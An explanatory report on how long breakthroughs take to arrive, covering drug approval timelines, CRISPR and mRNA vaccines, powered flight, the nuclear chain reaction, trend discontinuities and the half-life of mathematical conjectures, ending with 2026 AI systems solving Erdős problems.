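*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) applied a similar model to 138 cancer drugs and found more exceptions. Of the 73 drugs designed around a known target or based on biological molecules, 63 won approval after the established point. Researchers had found the other 65 by testing substances for a useful effect, without needing to know how they worked, and 44 of those won approval before that point. Maturity is therefore of little use in predicting the approval of drugs discovered by trial and error.

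Even for designed drugs, the established point isn't an absolute barrier. The FDA approved muromonab, one of the first monoclonal antibodies (a class of laboratory-made immune proteins), in 1986, 11 years after Köhler and Milstein published their method for making such antibodies. McNamee and Ledley, however, write that the first monoclonal antibodies reached the market more than 20 years after the technology began.

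Research maturity may still be a better guide to drug approval than elapsed years, mainly for ruling out early approvals. If research on a target is still growing exponentially, a designed drug is unlikely to be approved soon, however long ago the research began. Approval becomes plausible once growth has slowed, but the model cannot predict when it will happen, because the time from the established point to approval varied widely.

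The established point is also difficult to recognise as it happens. The curve depends on the eventual size of the literature, which is hard to estimate until growth slows, and McNamee and Ledley acknowledge that their method cannot predict when that will be. In their data, epigenetics, systems biology and synthetic biology were still growing exponentially, so the model could not assign them an established point. A temporary dip in publications could also be mistaken for maturity.

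In their one forecast, McNamee and Ledley expected the next wave of cancer drugs to come from fields reaching maturity, such as immunotherapy or even gene therapy, rather than from systems or synthetic biology. Five months later the FDA approved Kymriah, which treats leukaemia with the patient's own genetically altered immune cells. The forecast was right, but Kymriah was already far into clinical trials, so anyone following those trials could have made the same forecast.

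### CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines

CRISPR-Cas9 is a system that bacteria use to cut the DNA of invading viruses. In June 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that researchers could direct it to cut a chosen stretch of DNA. In January 2013 other groups reported using it to edit human cells. *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months* (Roberts, 2019) covers an interview session in which Charpentier described the gap as six months.

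The first approved CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, took another decade. It treats sickle-cell disease and beta-thalassaemia, inherited disorders of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, the manufacturer edits them so that they produce fetal haemoglobin, and doctors return them to the patient. The developers treated their first trial patient in 2019. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, authorised Casgevy on 16 November 2023, and the FDA approved it for sickle-cell disease on 8 December.

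AABB (2023), a professional association for transfusion medicine, reports that the trials included 45 patients with sickle-cell disease and 54 with beta-thalassaemia. Of these, 29 sickle-cell patients and 42 beta-thalassaemia patients had been in the trials long enough for the main interim analysis. These small trials were enough because the effect was large. Of the 29 sickle-cell patients, 28 had no severe pain crisis for at least a year, and faster laboratory work could not have shortened that year of observation.

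As with Hanney's overlapping tracks, Casgevy's lead time depends on which line of research it is measured from. It is 11 years from the 2012 experiment and 36 from 1987, when Japanese researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences that gave CRISPR its name. It is 15 years from 2008, when researchers identified BCL11A, the gene that suppresses fetal haemoglobin and whose activity Casgevy reduces. It is 75 years from 1948, when a doctor suggested that fetal haemoglobin protects infants from sickle-cell disease.

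This history fits the maturity argument fairly well, since the biology of the disease was already known when the new editing tool arrived. A forecaster in 2013 could reasonably have picked sickle-cell disease as an early use for CRISPR. The history also shows a weakness in the model, because the treatment's estimated maturity would differ greatly depending on whether the forecaster searched for papers on CRISPR or on fetal haemoglobin.

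An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into mouse muscle and found that the muscle made the encoded protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and colleagues reported that altering some of the building blocks of mRNA greatly reduced the unwanted immune reaction to it. The German company CureVac began testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013. According to *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era*, engineers had worked for decades on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells.

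Clinical development then took less than a year. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome of the COVID-19 virus was published on 11 January, and the FDA followed on 11 December. Both were emergency authorisations, and full FDA approval came in August 2021. *Monkey pox*, a review of the lessons of the pandemic, instead gives 326 days as the time from the emergence of the virus to the FDA's decision.

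| | CRISPR treatment (Casgevy) | mRNA vaccine (Pfizer–BioNTech) |
|---|---|---|
| Early groundwork | 1987, repeated DNA sequences | 1990, mRNA in mouse muscle |
| Result that made the method practical | 2012 | 2005 |
| First person treated with this product | 2019 | April 2020 |
| First authorisation | November 2023 | December 2020 |
| Practical method to authorisation | 11 years | 15 years |
| First person treated to authorisation | Just under 5 years | About 7 months |

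The vaccine took longer than the gene-editing treatment, despite its reputation for speed, when each is measured from the result that made its method practical. It was much faster only in clinical testing. Governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and developers overlapped trial phases normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading so widely that a phase 3 trial with more than 43,000 volunteers recorded the 170 cases it needed for its final analysis in under four months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many people.

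Urgency alone was not enough to develop mRNA vaccines quickly. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* compares companies that succeeded with companies that did not, even under the same national regulations, and finds an "overwhelming difference in technological readiness". This somewhat supports maturity as a predictor, but the comparison was made after the outcome was known, when it is easier to see which companies had been ready.

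*Towards the rapid and systematic assessment of vaccine technologies*, a 2026 editorial, puts the average time to bring a new vaccine to market at ten years. A forecaster in 2019 who relied on past averages would have badly overestimated the time needed for a COVID-19 vaccine. Someone who had examined the state of mRNA research might have expected a much faster response to a new virus, but could not have known when the virus would arrive.

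### The laboratory wait and the trial wait

For most drugs, trials and regulatory review take up a small part of the total time. In McNamee and colleagues' sample, the median time was about 29 years from initiation to the first trial and eight years from that trial to approval. McNamee and Ledley found that trials and review took an even smaller share for a group of cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, at seven of the 41 years.

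The trial wait is also the more regular of the two, ranging from 4 to 20 years in McNamee and colleagues' sample. If drugs not yet approved had the same chance of approval each year, with the same mean wait of 9.4 years, about a third would have won approval in less than four years, but none did. In normal times, planners can therefore be fairly confident that approval will take at least four years from the start of trials. But the start of trials is only weak evidence that a treatment will arrive, because most drugs that enter trials never win approval.

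Faster research could mainly shorten the laboratory wait. Halving that 29-year wait would save more than 14 years, whereas removing trials and review would save only eight. Better laboratory methods cannot directly speed up recruiting patients or observing them for long enough, but they can help indirectly by producing more effective treatments. In a standard comparison of two groups, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. However, a trial that must show a benefit lasting five years still takes at least five years.

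If research did speed up in this way, halving the laboratory wait but leaving the trial wait unchanged, the total would fall from about 37 years to 22 or 23. Forecasters would have less warning, and forecasts based on the old 37-year interval would place new treatments far too late. But forecasters would perhaps have more certainty, because trials, the most regular part of the total, would make up more than a third of it instead of about a fifth.

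There is little sign that the time from first clinical testing to approval has become much shorter. Slote Morris and colleagues list two studies by DiMasi that put it at 8.2 years in 1991 and 7.5 in 2003. The median for drugs approved from 2010 to 2014 was eight years, which is no improvement, although the samples differ. Regulators can reduce their own share of the delay, as Japan did after changing its policy on drug approvals.

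Governments now hope to repeat the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* describes American and international goals of having a new vaccine ready for review or authorisation about 100 days after a pandemic begins. This target is most plausible for a vaccine that reuses an existing method such as mRNA, because developers have already done much of the slow work.

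Recent successes such as Casgevy cannot show whether discoveries are spending less time in the laboratory, because slower ones from the same years have not yet reached patients.

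## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Investigators mostly measured the lags in weapons, inventions and medicine by looking back over finished work. Powered flight and the nuclear reactor are only two cases, but for each we have opinions that some of the best-informed people of the time gave shortly before it arrived. Several of them thought success was decades away or impossible.

### Wilbur Wright's two opinions of 1901

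Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, began testing gliders near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900. Their 1901 glider had almost twice the wing area of the first but produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. It also sometimes turned the opposite way from what they expected. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), Wilbur told Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had built gliders, that this result "completely upsets our theories". He thought it very doubtful that the brothers would return to Kitty Hawk that autumn.

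Wilbur's pessimism that summer became famous because he later told the story himself. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes him confessing in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. In two other versions given by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he said men would not fly within the brothers' lifetime or, as Orville remembered it, within a thousand years. These are recollections from years later, so the exact forecast is uncertain.

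In public, Wilbur was more hopeful. On 18 September 1901, four weeks after his letter, he gave a lecture called *Some Aeronautical Experiments* to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago. He divided the problem into three parts: wings that could lift the machine, an engine and propellers light enough to drive it, and a way to balance and steer it. He considered the first two partly solved. He gave no date for solving the third, but said that once someone had worked it out, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

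### What the Wrights could measure by the end of 1902

The missing lift was largely an error in the calculation. Engineers predicted lift by multiplying the wing's area by the square of the wind speed, a standard coefficient for air pressure, and a factor for the wing's shape and angle. As Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane*, their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, the coefficient was at least 20% too large, and the factor for a curved wing at a shallow angle was nearly 50% too large. Correcting all three reduces the predicted lift to

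1 / (1.15² × 1.20 × 1.50) ≈ 0.42

of the original figure. Interference between the upper and lower wings probably explains some of the remaining gap.

The brothers built two testing machines, measured nearly 50 wing shapes at many angles, and designed a new glider from the results. They then calculated that a powered machine would need an eight-horsepower motor weighing no more than 200 pounds. One manufacturer offered them a 135-pound motor with that rating, but they doubted the rating and built their own. Their motor was ready for its first power tests in six weeks and gave 12 horsepower when finished.

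| Precursor | State by the end of 1902 | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Control in the air | Nearly 1,000 glides in two months, some in winds of 36 miles an hour | The Wrights and visitors to their camp |
| Lift data | Tables for nearly 50 wing shapes | The Wrights and perhaps a few correspondents; still unpublished in 1908 |
| Engine weight | About 25 pounds per horsepower was enough | Anyone who knew both the motor trade and the Wrights' design |

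Only the Wrights had all three pieces of evidence. Chanute came close, because he had watched them glide, but in the autumn of 1903 he told them that designers usually allowed for losing 20% of an engine's power in transmission. The brothers had allowed 5%, and a 20% loss would have more than used up their power reserve. They measured the friction by hanging bags of sand from a drive chain and confirmed their own figure. Even a well-informed friend could therefore reasonably have expected, a few weeks before the machine flew, that it would fail.

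People further away were watching Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. He flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896 and then built a full-sized aircraft with money from the War Department. It crashed into the Potomac River on launch on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. American Heritage notes that the Wrights succeeded nine days after the second crash. On 17 December they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet. Anyone who judged the prospects of flight by Langley's project, the best known at the time, would have been most discouraged just before the Wrights succeeded.

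### Newcomb's argument from scale

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, published his doubts in *Is the Airship Coming?* in the same month as Wilbur's lecture. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so the smallest machine is the easiest to fly. He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

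The scaling law is correct for machines of identical design. The Wrights had encountered it as boys, when larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the original. The law shows that larger machines are harder to fly, but it doesn't give the size at which flight becomes impossible. Finding that limit requires measurements of lift and engine weight, and Newcomb considered steam and electric power but not the petrol engine.

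Newcomb also assumed much too high a speed. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), he calculated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, and asked how the pilot could land safely at that speed. The Wrights' machine had curved wings with about five times that area. It flew at about 45 feet per second through the air, but only ten feet per second over the ground because of a strong headwind.

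Newcomb's other argument resembled a base-rate argument. He wrote that, almost without exception, people had solved problems that defeated their predecessors only after discovering some force their predecessors knew nothing about. He gave no count of cases. A long history of failure can also include little practice. Wilbur had estimated that Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The Wrights' advantage came mainly from practice and measurement, not from a new force.

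The 1906 book also contains Newcomb's most famous judgement, that known materials, machinery and forces could not be combined into a practical machine for long flights. He considered this about as well demonstrated as any physical fact. The Wrights had first flown more than two years earlier, and in October 1905 they had stopped their experiments after flights of many miles. Newcomb had become more cautious since his 1903 article, which Today in Science History quotes as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see new natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the book he called this only "not impossible". Few people outside Dayton yet believed reports of the Wrights' flights, so most experts learned little from the breakthrough.

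### From the idea of a chain reaction to a reactor

Newcomb was wrong that flight required a new discovery, but atomic power did require one. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". He was right that bombarding atoms with particles, the method he was talking about, would not produce useful power. Most particles missed their targets, so experimenters used far more energy than they released.

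Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own later account, thought of a way around the problem that month. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could trigger the release of two more. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

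Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but mistook the products for new, heavier elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch recognised that the nucleus had split, a process Frisch named fission. That same month Szilard, who had not heard the news, wrote to the British Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw his patent.

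By the spring of 1939, teams in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium releases more than one neutron on average. Fermi, now in the United States, still needed hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite and tens of tonnes of uranium to sustain a chain reaction. His team achieved a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The lead time was just over nine years from Szilard's idea and just under four from the discovery of fission.

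Nobody in 1933 could have calculated the nine-year wait, because it included a search of unknown length. The search would never have ended if no available element had released enough neutrons, and it could have ended more than four years sooner if Fermi's group had recognised fission in 1934. After the discovery of fission, the remaining wait depended mainly on engineering and money, which physicists could at least try to estimate. Without the war, they would probably have had much less money. The idea was a precursor of the reactor, but fission was the first precursor that could support a forecast of when the reactor would arrive.

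### Can insiders see a breakthrough coming?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses these cases to argue that even insiders may get no clear warning. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, but his argument concerns technology in general:

- People who say that something is fifty years away often mean only that they cannot see how to do it. They may feel the same way two years before success as they did fifty years before.
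- The date depends on what the leading group knows. Everyone else is judging from older or poorer information.
- Experts judge difficulty by the tools they have, although later tools may make the same work easy.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that confident forecasts of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He accepts that signs exist but expects people to dispute what they mean. He compares this to a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which a room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent signal for AGI.

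Yudkowsky's example from Fermi is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. This probably comes from Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the fact that a reactor was later built does not by itself prove Fermi wrong. A 10% chance of a nuclear weapon was also enough warning for a government to start preparing. Yudkowsky mentions a second forecast, in which Fermi put nuclear power fifty years away, but says he no longer has the citation.

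A commenter on the essay compares such forecasters to someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Even just before the one appears, that person should still expect to need 20 more rolls. If breakthroughs have a constant hazard rate, the comparison suggests that the forecasters' judgement was reasonable, but it also supports Yudkowsky's conclusion.

A more serious objection is that people remember these misjudgements because they were wrong. Suppose experts on 100 different problems each correctly estimate a constant hazard with a mean wait of 50 years. The number of problems solved within the next two years would be about

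100 × (1 − e^(−2/50)) ≈ 4.

Collections of bad predictions would include those four experts, but few people would quote the other 96. The record of flight shows this kind of selection. *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, a Scientific American report on a long-distance flight, brought up Newcomb's verdict again because events had just disproved it.

Forecasters have also erred by expecting success too soon. A MetaFilter commenter responding to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. In aviation, the Wright brothers recall "high hope" between 1885 and 1900 that the age of flight was at hand. Hiram Maxim then abandoned his work after spending $100,000, and the glider pilots Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in crashes. Someone who treated Maxim's 8,000-pound machine as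 a precursor because it could lift itself off the ground would have expected success about ten years too early.

Wilbur's later forecasts erred in both directions. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, dated 1 January 1908, he noted that French enthusiasts had predicted two years earlier that they would surpass his feats within three months, and had failed. He stood by his own prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris. This was much less than Wilbur and Orville had done in 1905, but the gap was closing faster than Wilbur had expected.

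Yudkowsky accepts part of the objection, granting that people who said flight was decades away were sometimes right. But selection undermines his claim that such misjudgements happen "very often", because a list of famous errors can't show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that would require scoring all the forecasts made in some period, including the forgotten ones. The narrower claim that detailed knowledge of a field doesn't guarantee a good estimate of timing is unaffected by selection.

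Insiders had some warning in both cases. The Wrights had good evidence by October 1902, about 14 months before their first powered flight. Physicists had good evidence in early 1939, nearly four years before the first reactor and more than six before the first atomic bomb. Even six years would have been too short for the defence planners who wanted a horizon of 10 to 20 years. Outsiders also lost much of their warning when American physicists began withholding fission research from publication in 1940.

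### How often progress jumps

Another way to avoid relying on famous stories is to count how often technology departs sharply from its previous trend. The research group AI Impacts did this to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), by Katja Grace and colleagues, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

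AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years, classed those of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

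The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of them. These 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, but such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress. Someone extending a trend would therefore rarely be hugely surprised, but would occasionally miss a lot of progress.

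Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate analysis of 50 technologies, estimated that about four of them (8%) would show a large and robust jump, and its author suspected that this was also too high.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The figure is so large partly because earlier explosives had improved very slowly. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence was weak. Nuclear weapons therefore greatly increased the explosive energy one aircraft could carry, but may not have made that energy cheaper.

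How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. A forecaster who allowed for that acceleration would have been much less surprised by the ship.

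The airspeed records begin in 1903, so there is no earlier rate against which the Wrights' first flight could appear as a jump. The only jump in the series of more than ten years came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the record 19 years ahead of trend. Aviation's effect is clearer in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic, where AI Impacts found a 351-year jump in 1919, with the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Someone tracking only that measure would have seen no sign of the breakthrough until nearly 16 years after Kitty Hawk.

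A jump in a trend can also come with warning. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but Parisians had seen it under construction for two years.

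## Mathematical conjectures and the wait for a proof

Lead times are easier to date in mathematics than for weapons, drugs and aircraft, where the intervals depend heavily on which events mark the start and end. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. The precursor is the conjecture, which someone proposes in a known year, and the breakthrough is an accepted proof or disproof. Open conjectures stay on record, so researchers can include waits that have not yet ended.

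### A half-life of about a century

In April 2020, AI Impacts, the group that counted jumps in technology trends, published Bergal's study of these waits, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

The group analyzed unsolved conjectures with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An unsolved conjecture counts as a survivor up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 60, and two more are still open at ages 30 and 80. At age 20, three of the four remain unsolved. At age 60, only two are still under observation and one of them is solved, so the estimated share still unsolved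 is ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. The estimated share falls below half at 60 years, whereas the average of the two completed waits is only 40.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100, fitted the results closely. The fit excluded the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated share there was zero and the spreadsheet function could not accept a zero. This matters little, since the curve would put the share at about 1% by then.

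A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year and a mean wait of 169 years. Because an exponential wait is memoryless, an open conjecture has about an 11% chance of being solved within the next 20 years whether it is ten years old or two hundred. Under this model, the long time people have worked on a famous problem is not evidence that it is nearly solved.

It is slightly surprising that the fit is so good, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the average hazard should then fall as the easy ones drop out. Suppose half of them have a hazard of 5% a year and the other half 0.3%:

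| Age of the problems | Easy ones among those still unsolved | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 2.7% a year |
| 50 years | 9% | 0.7% a year |
| 100 years | 1% | 0.3% a year |

The average hazard falls by almost 90%, even though no problem has become harder. The Wikipedia data show no obvious fall of this kind. Perhaps the conjectures on the list are similar in difficulty, better mathematical tools offset the loss of the easy problems, or the easy problems never got onto the list.

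### Famous problems and forgotten ones

Bergal warns that a conjecture may be famous because it was hard to solve, which would lengthen the measured waits. Another bias would shorten them, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it.

Counting only famous conjectures could make the average wait for a proof look much longer. Suppose conjectures are proved at a constant rate of 5% a year, so the mean wait is 20 years, but only those still open after 30 years become famous. About 22% would qualify, and their average wait from proposal to proof would be 50 years. Measuring from the date a conjecture became famous would correct the error and give 20 years again, but AI Impacts measured from the date it was proposed.

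A list that someone drew up before the outcomes were known offers a partial check. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes, only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had fallen in the 26 years before the recent claims by users of AI. The AI Impacts curve predicts

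7 × (1 − 2^(−26/117)) ≈ 1.0.

The agreement is encouraging but weak. A half-life of 50 years predicts about two solutions and a half-life of 300 years predicts about 0.4, so one solution would not be surprising in either case.

Less famous problems may be solved sooner. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count 652 that were open in August 2026. The site's numbering runs to at least 1,206, so at most about 54% were open. If the problems were 50 years old on average, that share implies a half-life of about 56 years, half the Wikipedia figure. This estimate is crude, because the average age is a guess and AI had already solved some of the problems. It is still consistent with the Wikipedia list being biased toward hard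 problems.

Some obscure problems may also have stayed open because nobody was working on them, in which case their age mostly reflects neglect. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques.

### When scientists do their best work

Research on careers has found a similar lack of regular timing. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they published. If a scientist has published 40 of the 50 papers they will ever publish, there is therefore a 20% chance that the most-cited one is still to come. Great papers often appear early or in mid-career because scientists tend to publish more papers then.

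A breakthrough here means a scientist's most-cited paper, which is a much looser test than a proof because every published scientist has one. *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu et al., 2018) also qualified the finding. It found that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together, although the run can begin at any point in the sequence of papers. One major paper is therefore a reason to expect another soon, but this is hard to use as a warning, because citations take years to accumulate and the run may be over before anyone can recognise it.

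### AI systems and open problems

The conjecture study ended in 2020, when people were still solving almost all open problems without AI. The first prominent claim that this had changed came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the AI company OpenAI, announced that its GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The claim was wrong. According to SoylentNews, Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Those problems had been solved years earlier than the record showed, and errors of this kind would also make measured waits too long.

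Stronger results followed in 2026. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers. In July OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than half a century (Howlett 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). OpenAI announced ten more results in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recently published ideas without proper citation.

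Announcements like these cannot give a hazard rate, because companies rarely report how many problems their systems failed to solve. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős so that failures would be counted too. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems, looking for the most difficult and interesting. For each one, a solution by a person would have to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

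Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four systems solved none.

In further attempts, most with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. One was a problem Erdős posed in 1931, which asks how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and their largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Other mathematicians had found sets whose largest member is smaller, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's counterexample shows that it can fall below any fixed fraction.

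The repeated attempts also show that some problems were much harder for Astra than others. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but made 172 attempts on 56 others and solved none. This split would be almost impossible if every attempt had the same chance of success. Age did not separate the easy problems from the hard ones, since the 95-year-old problem was among the five Astra solved.

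But a problem that is hard for one system may be easy for the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the additional solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### How much of the October release is verified?

OpenAI's 6 October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, which suggests a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result needed computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

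That rate is hard to interpret without a list of the failures, which the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. If it did, the time from question to proof could be only hours, and those results would be weak evidence of how long established conjectures remain open.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. By late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable,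 but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even after a proof has been written in Lean, it can be unclear whether the wait is over. Lean confirms that the code proves the formal statement at the top of the file, but a mathematician must still check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. Late in October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. After the physicists reviewing the proof released its Lean code, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof established only a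 weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes.

The most important claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would tightly constrain how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists declared the proof correct the next day. A more cautious account in the same newspaper found no report that an outsider had confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* still called the result unconfirmed, although it had passed extensive automated checks by 25 November. The proof is probably correct, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard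 said he was 98 or 99% certain of it.

If the proof holds, the conjecture was open for 167 years. On the AI Impacts curve, 37% of conjectures stay open at least that long, so neither the length of the wait nor its end in 2026 would look unusual. A faster pace of discovery would be visible only if many problems were solved at around the same time.

### What happens when the hazard changes

Suppose the yearly hazard for a class of conjectures rises from 0.7% to 7%. The half-life is ln 2 divided by the hazard, so it falls from about 100 years to about 10. A forecaster who still uses the old rate for 100 open problems will soon be badly wrong:

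| Years after the change | Solutions expected at 0.7% a year | Solutions expected at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 30 |
| 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 20 | 13 | 75 |
| 50 | 30 | 97 |

More historical data would not have helped, because the record up to the day of the change is the same whether or not the hazard is about to rise. A longer record would only make the forecaster more confident in the 0.7% figure.

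The AI Impacts curve could even hide a change in the hazard that had already begun. It groups solutions by the age of the conjecture, so a problem solved at age 50 in 1850 counts the same as one solved at age 50 in 2015. To see whether the hazard was rising over time, a forecaster would also need to separate the solutions by calendar year.

Watching many problems at once would reveal the change fairly soon. The chance of four or more solutions among 100 problems in one year is about 0.5% at the old rate and about 91% at the new rate. A forecaster who set four as the threshold would probably notice the change within a year and would rarely raise a false alarm. Someone watching a single conjecture would probably see no solution for years, and even a solution would not show that the rate had changed.

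The Erdős benchmark easily passed such a threshold. With a half-life of 117 years, we would expect about 0.1 solutions to 68 problems in three months. Instead, 17 were solved in no more than three months. If that pace continued, the half-life would be about seven months, but it would be a mistake to forecast from this figure because many of the solutions came from one release, and the 51 remaining problems are probably harder on average for current systems. The pace could slow sharply until a better system arrives.

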